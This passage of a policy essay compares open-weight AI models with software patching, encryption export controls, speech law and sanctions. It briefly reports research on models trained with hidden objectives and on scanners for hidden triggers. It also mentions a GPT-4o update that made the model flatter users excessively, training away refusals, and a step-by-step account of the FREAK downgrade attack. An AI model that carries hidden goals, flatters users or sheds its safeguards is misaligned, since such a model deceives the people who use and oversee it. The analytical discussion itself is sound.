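4. The maintainers release the corrected version and announce the flaw. OpenSSL did this on 7 April 2014, six days after Google's report. Debian went back to an older version of XZ on 28 March 2024, the day before Freund's public warning.
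5. The owner of each affected machine installs the new version.

The last stage takes longest because it depends on so many people. One measure of its speed is the half-life, the time in which half of the remaining exposed machines get the patch. If the half-life is *h* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). With a half-life of 30 days, a quarter of the machines remain exposed after 60 days and an eighth after 90.

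Heartbleed seemed to follow this curve for only the first month. The company Errata Security scanned the internet and found 600,000 vulnerable servers when the flaw became public and about 320,000 a month later, according to TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers*. With a 30-day half-life, 150,000 would have remained after two months. But Ben-Mayor (2014) reported in *300k servers remain vulnerable to Heartbleed* that about 300,000 remained, and that Errata thought people had stopped even trying to patch them.

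Two groups of owners fit these figures better than one. Suppose that half of the 600,000 servers have attentive owners, who patch them with a half-life of seven days, and that nobody patches the other half. After 30 days, 300,000 × (1/2)^(30/7) ≈ 15,000 of the first group remain exposed, for a total of 315,000. After 60 days the total is just over 300,000. The seven-day half-life is invented, but the largest sites did patch that quickly, with no vulnerable servers left among the 500 most visited sites within 48 hours.

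Even owners who installed the patch often didn't finish the repair. Heartbleed could have exposed a server's private key, so a careful owner also had to replace the site's certificate, the file that proves its identity, and revoke the old one. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) examined certificates that require stricter identity checks. Weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 88%.

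Updating has been slower still for Log4j. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports that vulnerable versions made up 40% of its downloads in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The share was still 13% in 2025, when Sonatype, which runs the main public store of Java components, counted more than 42 million vulnerable downloads. These figures count downloads, not machines, and an automated system may download the same file thousands of times. Across all vulnerable components, about 95% of downloads are of components that already have a safer version, so a lack of patches can't be the explanation. Developers copy old settings that name a particular version, or use a component without knowing that it contains Log4j.

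The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j, in 2022 and called it an "endemic vulnerability" that might remain in systems for a decade or longer, as quoted in HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board makes security hygiene software ecosystem recommendations after Log4j*. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. But the board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than experts predicted, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so the number of exposed systems is only a rough guide to the damage.

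### Looking for a fault in weights

Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to summarise patient records, and the model sometimes drops the word "no", so that a patient with no allergy to penicillin appears to have one. The first stage of repair works well because the hospital can tell the developer exactly which weights, settings and input produced the error, and the developer or anyone else can reproduce it. This can be harder with a closed model, because the version behind the service may have changed since.

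A model's developer can't look up the faulty line, as a programmer could with OpenSSL. The error comes from the combined effect of billions of numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that interpretability methods were not yet practical for the largest models, so access to those models did little to help this research.

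The methods have improved since then. Researchers can now identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, such as a city or an error in a program, and follow part of the path from a question to its answer. Anthropic published a method for tracing such paths in 2025 and said that it gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model did. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for hidden triggers in open-weight models, which it had tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. These tools can find evidence of a fault, but they can't prove that a model has none, and they rarely identify a small set of weights that a developer could correct safely.

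In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. Access clearly helped, which supports the case for openness. But the result also suggests that weights alone may not be enough, since the successful teams could search the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish.

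Some faults in model files are ordinary software faults. Certain file formats can run code when a user loads the model, and Sonatype describes models on Hugging Face that opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. Many such uploads seem to be researchers' demonstrations. Scanners can find this kind of code, and safer formats prevent it. The lessons of software security therefore apply here almost unchanged, though they don't help when a model fails to refuse a request it should refuse.

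To correct that error, the developer would probably collect examples of it and train the model further. This may work, but the developer can show only that the error has become rarer in tests, and the extra training may make the model worse at something else. OpenSSL's patch, by contrast, removed Heartbleed completely by adding a check on the stated length.

### A better version and the copies of the old one

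The later stages of repair are also less developed for models. A CVE number identifies the affected versions of a piece of software, but models have no established equivalent for errors of behaviour. If the fault was in a version of Qwen, some of the many models adapted from it would have inherited the fault and others might have lost it in fine-tuning, so someone would have to test each one.

The developer can then publish a better version, but it can't update or recall the copies that people already have. The hospital has to download the new model, test it on all its other tasks and repeat any fine-tuning of its own. The developer of a closed model makes the change once, on its own servers. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If OpenAI had published those weights, some people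 would still be running them.

Defenders of open weights can reply that OpenSSL's developers can't recall old copies either, and that the Log4j figures show how many people never update. This is a good answer to the claim that only weights are irrevocable. Seger and colleagues say software patches are easily distributed through automatic updates, but acknowledge that users more often than not fail to install them. Software's advantage at this stage of repair is smaller than critics of open weights tend to assume.

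A second reply is that better models replace old ones. Interest in a new open model fades within weeks, so a faulty one may lose most of its users faster than the vulnerable versions of Log4j did. The hospital could switch to a competitor's model without waiting for a repair. This reply is convincing for people who want the best model available, but companies that have built a model into a product may keep it for years, as they do with old Java components.

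### Safeguards that survive further training

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train these safeguards away. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning, so that later training would have less to bring back.

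The team, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, chose biology as its example. A filter first searched the training text for a list of terms and passed every document that contained fewer than two of them. This step approved more than 90% of the text with very little computing. A small language model could then judge the rest, separating ordinary biology from the material of concern. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every document the first had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

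O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models with expert-written questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They continued to do poorly through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, or 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood.

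The result is encouraging, but the protection has limits. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training text, and a determined group could use more. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, applied after training, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information. The models were also small and, by design, not competitive with others of their size.

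Filtering training data also works better for knowledge than for skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model. But writing persuasive fraudulent emails takes only ordinary writing ability, and finding flaws in software takes the same skill for attack and defence. Developers also have to filter before training, so filtering can't repair a model that is already public.

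### Users who do not want the repair

The hospital wants its model repaired because the error harms its own patients. Software patches, too, usually protect the person who installs them. But Seger and colleagues point out that safety updates often remove abilities from a model, which gives users who want those abilities a reason to keep the old version. Someone who uses a model for fraud will never install an update that stops it from helping. In terms of the half-life, that person's copy is like the servers that nobody ever patches, except that its user has deliberately left it unpatched.

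Software has a milder version of this problem. The owner of a hacked home router may not notice that criminals are using it to attack other people, so has little reason to update it. But the owner would not object to the patch, so an automatic update or the internet provider can solve the problem, whereas a person who misuses a model would undo the repair.

Seger and colleagues therefore doubt that the security benefits of open-source software will transfer to highly capable models. They use a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing software tends to favour defenders, because attackers could often find the flaws anyway, many people can help with repairs, and a patch usually removes the flaw. Publishing a highly capable model gives attackers more that they could not have obtained otherwise, and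 the available repairs are partial and hard to spread. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and say the balance will differ from model to model.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), disputes that closed models offer much more control. He is responding to Amodei, who warned Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor the abuse of published weights or revoke access to them. Krikorian replies that revocation is a term of the contract under which a laboratory sells access, not a feature of the model. It therefore applies only to the laboratory's customers, and he thinks the people Amodei fears were never among them. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and most developers of the strongest ones are beyond the US government's reach.

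He is right that Anthropic can't switch off Kimi K3 by cutting off a customer's access to Claude, but some dangerous users have been Anthropic's customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that it had banned the group's accounts. The group could then have switched to an open model, but a weaker one, since open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Banning such users gives defenders roughly that long to patch their systems before an open model of the same ability is available.

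Krikorian's argument is therefore strongest for abilities that open models already have, where withholding one more model changes little. It is weaker for a developer deciding whether to publish something more capable than any existing open model. In that case, Seger and colleagues recommend a staged release, in which the developer first offers access through its own servers, watches how people use the model and adds safeguards as problems appear. They take the need for many safeguards as a sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse. OpenSSL's maintainers, by contrast, needed only six days of secrecy because they could count on most users wanting the patch.

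## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s and what they achieved

In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption out of software sold abroad, and in 2000 it lifted most of the restrictions. Opponents of restrictions on open weights often cite this episode because the rules seem to have failed and damaged security.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the most advanced methods belonged mostly to soldiers, diplomats and spies, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert review of US encryption policy. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, so the government listed encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. Americans could use any encryption within the United States,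 but companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. The department had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review its decision.

### What a 40-bit key could protect

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in about 13 days. A thousand such computers would need about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

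In 1992 the US government agreed with the software industry to make it easier to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

The rules also limited the public keys that programs use to agree on a secret key, in most cases to 512 bits. An attacker breaks a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting a large number into its two prime factors, which is much faster than trying every value. A 512-bit public key is therefore far weaker than a 128-bit secret key. Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit key in 1999.

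### PGP, printed code and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached foreign computers. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

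Opponents also exploited the rules' different treatment of software and books. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption source code but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the next year. When a new version came out in 1997, its developers printed more than 6,000 pages of code and legally shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program.

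The government had meanwhile proposed a compromise. The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. For this to work, each phone had to send a block of data from which the police could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum and would not work if the check failed.

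In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that 16 bits were too few. A user could cheat by generating random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes on the hardware he tested. The call would then have strong encryption, but the block would be useless to the police. Lack of demand probably hurt Clipper more than this flaw did, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone when the American government held a copy of its key.

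### Bernstein's lawsuit and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for him. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). They concluded that the First Amendment covered Snuffle's source code, but expressed no opinion on compiled code. The ruling has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing, but other courts have cited it widely.

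By then the government was already loosening its controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In late 1996 the president moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and eased the rules for banks and for products with key recovery, which kept a spare key as Clipper did. In 1998 the administration relaxed controls on 56-bit keys. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The January 2000 rule also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

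Bernstein's case was one of several pressures on the government. Software companies had lobbied for years, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift the controls.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weak keys outlasted the rules. Browsers and servers begin an encrypted connection by agreeing on a method, and to satisfy the export rules programmers had put weak "export" methods on the list. Many servers still accepted these in 2015, when researchers found two ways to force them on users who had never asked for them. The first, FREAK, works like this:

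1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary, strong connection. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, intercepts the request and asks for the export method instead.
2. The server still supports that method, so it sends a 512-bit public key with a valid signature.
3. The browser should reject the key, since it never asked for an export method. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted it.
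4. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt the secret on which the whole connection depends.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and recovers the secret. This took hours on rented computers, but many servers used the same key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance. The attacker can then read and alter everything the user sends or receives.

Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted export-grade encryption, as did 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. LWN noted that the US National Security Agency's website was also affected.

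Logjam, announced two months later, attacks Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. The server chooses a large prime *p* and a number *g*, keeps a secret *b*, and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *gᵇ* by *p*. The browser keeps its own secret, *a*, and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*. Both can then calculate *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*, but an eavesdropper would first have to work out *a* or *b*, which is very hard if *p* is large. The export method limited *p* to 512 bits. The server's signature did not cover the choice of method, so even a correctly programmed browser could accept the export prime as an ordinary one.

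In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe how they made the attack fast. Most of the calculation depends only on a prime number, *p*, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one, which came with the Apache web server. After a week of preparation for that prime, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. They found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. A third attack, DROWN, exploited 40-bit export encryption in March 2016.

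These percentages measure exposure to the attacks, and there is no public record of criminals using them on a large scale. FREAK also needed a faulty browser. Software companies were free to remove the export methods after 2000, but the industry neglected the weakness the government had created for 15 years. Once people knew about it, repair was quick, and Censys later found the export method on only 6.5% of servers with trusted certificates, down from 36.7%.

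### Lost sales and foreign products

Nobody measured lost sales well, because foreign customers who reject an American product rarely explain why. The National Research Council thought it plausible that the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, forecast that the American economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The government lifted most of the controls within two years, so the forecast could not be properly tested.

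Foreign substitutes existed. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, including at least 167 with strong encryption. But the number of products is a poor measure of sales, and American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems. The National Research Council also doubted that ending the controls would by itself secure foreign markets for American encryption products.

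Open-source developers moved encryption work abroad. Two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free encryption library called SSLeay, which became OpenSSL. Debian kept its encryption software on servers outside the United States. Another Australian program, Fortify, altered the export version of Netscape's browser to restore 128-bit keys. The State Department required that users be unable to change the encryption in exported programs, but a patient person could still do so by modifying the compiled program. People who train the refusals out of an open-weight model are similarly removing a restriction that its developer built in.

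### What the controls delayed

The National Research Council concluded that the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less in the long run.

The controls partly achieved those aims. Most people outside North America who used an American browser in the mid-1990s had 40-bit encryption. In 1996 Lotus gave foreign customers of its office program Notes 64-bit keys, but included 24 bits of each key in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA had to search 2⁴⁰ keys, while anyone else had to search 2⁶⁴, about 17 million times as many. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent public-key encryption, and Susan Landau, both critics of the controls, have argued that the controls also slowed the spread of strong encryption inside the United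 States, because companies preferred to sell one version everywhere.

It is harder to say how long the controls delayed encryption. Most people still don't encrypt their email themselves a quarter of a century after the rules changed, so inconvenience and indifference would have slowed the spread of encryption anyway.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreign governments and criminals, who could use PGP from 1991. Clipper and key recovery also failed to give the police reliable access. If the aim was broader national security, the controls were counterproductive, because the government weakened software that its own citizens and agencies went on using.

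A similar distinction applies to model weights. A government might restrict a model to give hospitals and banks six months to repair their systems. That restriction would fail if the model spread sooner or if nobody used the six months, but the model's eventual spread wouldn't prove that it had failed.

### Whether the same weaknesses would defeat controls on weights

Encryption was easy to reimplement because mathematicians had published the main methods in the 1970s, and a competent programmer could turn them into a working program. In 1995 the British cryptographer Adam Back wrote one of them in three lines of code, which protesters printed on T-shirts. AI researchers have published many of their methods too, but a hobbyist can't afford the training run needed to replace a model that its developer withholds. Distillation and existing open-weight models do make it cheaper for a company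 to come close to matching such a model.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 810 million printed pages at 500 numbers a page, so nobody will export them as a book. But copying the 810-gigabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than two hours. A control on weights can therefore be much stronger than the encryption rules until someone publishes or steals the file, but hardly any stronger after that.

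Foreign suppliers would weaken American controls on open-weight models more than they weakened the encryption controls of the 1990s. Foreign encryption products were numerous but mostly obscure, whereas Chinese companies publish some of the strongest and most popular open-weight models, and an American rule against publishing weights would not bind them. However, far fewer countries can train such models than could write encryption programs, so an agreement among those countries, or a control on the chips they need, is more likely to work than an agreement on encryption was.

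The damage from FREAK and Logjam has no close equivalent in a ban on publishing weights. Those attacks worked because one protocol supported both strong and weak encryption, and an attacker could switch a user from strong to weak. A hospital that runs a strong model doesn't become less safe because a weaker model exists. The episode is a better warning against requiring developers to build weaknesses into shared software. A ban on strong open models could still harm defenders by leaving them with worse tools.

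### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein won because people read source code, and nobody can read weights that way. Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine and that even a skilled engineer can't understand them by looking at them. He therefore sees no general constitutional right to distribute them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise classifies releasing weights as conduct, not speech.

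Other organisations expect more protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor any policy on open models to the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues more firmly that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of these models. Two older rulings support this view. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the court held that the amendment protects source code in general because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the court presumed that even compiled code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another.

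A newer ruling is less favourable. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey prohibited giving such files to residents who lack a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that code can be speech, but that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. "Purely functional code" is not protected. Courts should consider the kind of code, who sends it to whom, and how and why they use it. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had said too little about them.

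Under this test, a laboratory that sends weights to researchers who study how models work would have a better claim than a company that publishes weights for customers to run. The test may change, because Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026).

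Weights might also be protected indirectly, because of the speech that models produce. A government can't ban a video game just because its compiled code is unreadable, since players have a right to the game itself. If a model's answers are protected speech, its users might object to a ban on weights for the same reason. Rozenshtein replies that most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. Courts also have not decided whether the answers are protected. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call them speech, and the parties then settled the case, as Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. Lyons thinks many or all such answers deserve protection, as does TechFreedom in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), while the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that nobody is communicating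 when a model produces text.

The government may restrict weights even if they count as speech. In the DVD case, the court upheld the ban because it targeted what the software did, not any idea it expressed. A licensing rule for weights would also be easier to defend than the encryption rules if it had clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to a judge. But the rule could not easily stop researchers from publishing papers on how to train a model, because the First Amendment clearly protects such publication.

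Export officials were often willing to release a compiled program while keeping its source code under stricter control, because source code was easier to modify. Courts gave source code more protection because people could read it. Model weights are easy to modify but impossible to read, so governments have the same reason to control them that officials had for controlling source code, and publishers can't make the argument that won Bernstein's case.

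## Open source under sanctions and great-power rivalry

The American encryption rules of the 1990s covered a whole technology. More recent restrictions are mostly meant to keep particular countries, companies and people from using software that everyone else may use. Open-source software can be exempt because the Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A programmer who posts source code on a public website normally needs no licence, even if people in Iran or North Korea download it.

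The exemption covers published code, but a company may still need a licence to sell support, send unpublished code or store someone's private files. The Treasury Department also runs separate sanctions, which forbid Americans to deal with listed people, companies and governments. Together, these rules give the US government power over the site that hosts a project, the accounts on it, the people who run the project, its trademarks, its paid services and its future updates, but not over the copies that people already have.

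### GitHub and Huawei

In July 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, restricted accounts it linked to Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Their owners could still read and copy public projects, but they lost paid services and access to their private repositories, code stores that only invited people can see. GitHub said the law did not let it warn them first, but they could get private work back by making it public.

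Developers could easily move their code elsewhere, since Git gives every contributor a complete copy with its history, but moving colleagues and years of discussion was harder. In January 2021 GitHub obtained a Treasury licence to offer its full service in Iran, which removed much of the reason to leave. The more lasting replacement came from China, which the restrictions had not touched. In 2020 its industry ministry chose Gitee, a Chinese site, to build a national alternative to GitHub. Two years later Gitee began checking code by hand before making it public, so its users were now under the Chinese government's control instead of the US government's.

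In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on its Entity List, and American suppliers then needed a licence to export to it. Huawei could keep using Android's open core, but Google stopped supplying its app store and other closed services for new Huawei phones. These services were hard to replace, and few customers outside China wanted a phone without them. Further rules in 2020 cut Huawei off from the factories that made its best chips, and its phone sales collapsed.

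Huawei replaced Android with HarmonyOS. The 2021 phone version still contained a lot of Android's open code and ran Android apps, which gave Huawei time to write its own components and persuade Chinese developers to support them. The version released in October 2024 had no Android code and no longer ran Android apps. Earlier that year, HarmonyOS had overtaken Apple's system in phone sales in China, though it had hardly any users elsewhere. American policy badly damaged Huawei's business abroad, but it also led to a phone system that Google has no influence over. Huawei had a very large engineering staff and a home market where people already lived without Google's services, advantages that most companies lack.

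### RISC-V and the Linux maintainers

RISC-V International moved from the US state of Delaware, where it began, to Switzerland in March 2020, before anyone had restricted it. The organisation maintains an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out) that chip designers can use without paying a company such as Arm. It had announced the move in November 2019, when Huawei's troubles were in the news, saying that its members were worried about political disruption.

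The published RISC-V standard was already outside US export rules, so RISC-V International's move to Switzerland mainly protected its contracts, meetings and trademark. In 2023 several members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to require Americans to get a licence before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V, and the move would not exempt American members such as Google and Qualcomm from such a rule. Chinese companies have meanwhile adopted RISC-V widely, partly in case they lose access to Arm's technology.

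In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, removed about a dozen people with links to Russia from the kernel's list of maintainers. He cited only "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds refused to reverse the change, and another developer later explained that people who worked for companies on the US Treasury's sanctions list could not remain listed as maintainers.

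The Russian maintainers' code remained in the kernel, and anyone in Russia can still download each new release. But the maintainers lost the authority to approve changes, and some drivers are no longer maintained by the person who knew them best. Russia's digital ministry said it would build a separate Linux community with friendly countries. That would be difficult because each release takes so many developers, and Russian distributors still use the original kernel.

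### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose money is whose when it comes out. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. GitHub took down the code and suspended its developers' accounts. But the program kept running on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers, and its developers had given up the ability to change or stop it.

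Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply because most exchanges and websites avoided it. A professor at Johns Hopkins University republished the code, and the Treasury soon clarified that Americans could copy and discuss it. The North Korean hackers moved to another mixer, Sinbad. When the authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023, the hackers returned to Tornado Cash.

An American appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024. The law let the department block foreigners' property, but the judges reasoned that code nobody can alter or withdraw is nobody's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but prosecutors could still pursue the developers. That August, a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

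### What the US government can reach in a published model

The US government could make Hugging Face, an American company, remove Moonshot's models, but copies would remain on Chinese sites and on users' own machines. The government has another way to restrict the use of large models, because few people can run them on their own hardware. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users rent machines from hosting companies, which a regulator can identify and fine.

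The kind of sanction also matters. The Entity List restricts what others may export to a company, but not what they may obtain from it. If the Commerce Department listed Moonshot, American suppliers could not freely sell it chips, but an American business could keep running Kimi K3. Treasury sanctions would also rule out partnerships such as the one Moonshot had with Cursor.

The United States briefly had an export rule for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B. Published weights were exempt regardless of the computing used to train them, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. There is little point in controlling something that anyone can download,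 but exempting published weights also meant that a company could free its model from the export rules by publishing its weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A new regulation in November 2026 formally removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

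Closed models proved easier to control, even without that rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order within a few weeks, according to a Shenzhen city trade bulletin (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026). The episode gave foreign customers a new reason to prefer open weights, because no such order could have switched off Kimi K3.

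### Distillation and the sanctions that did not come

The main American complaint about Chinese developers is that they distil American models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's gains and credited architectural changes, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports.

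Both sides could be partly right, because a developer can improve its architecture and also train on a competitor's outputs. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing Moonshot's training data and the American companies' records.

So far the US government has threatened Chinese open-weight developers more than it has punished them. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026). During the scare over Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies guilty of theft through distillation, The Straits Times reported.

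By mid-October the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that combined bans on government purchases with technical defences by the laboratories. For example, altering the earlier part of a conversation can help users extract a model's reasoning, so Anthropic stopped them from doing it.

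In November officials were considering an even milder measure, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose its use of Qwen. The Straits Times reports that the plan's supporters hoped to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing, but that it was unclear how much backing they had. One of the government's own websites had also used a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

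### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The strongest American measure of 2026 concerned chips. The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as demand in China fell.

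Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 333 B200s, which explains why The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at 750 chips and VOA puts it at about 330.

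ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each B200 sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 333 of them would need about two years for such a run. A data centre below the threshold can therefore run experiments and train smaller models, but it can hardly pretrain a leading one.

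National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between connected sites. Suppliers also need a licence if someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already rent out this much computing must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

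Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. VOA attributes both forecasts to unnamed people close to the companies, and neither can be tested yet. VOA also quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who thinks that of the two American measures, blocking distillation would slow the smaller updates between major releases, while the chip rule would affect the large pretraining runs.

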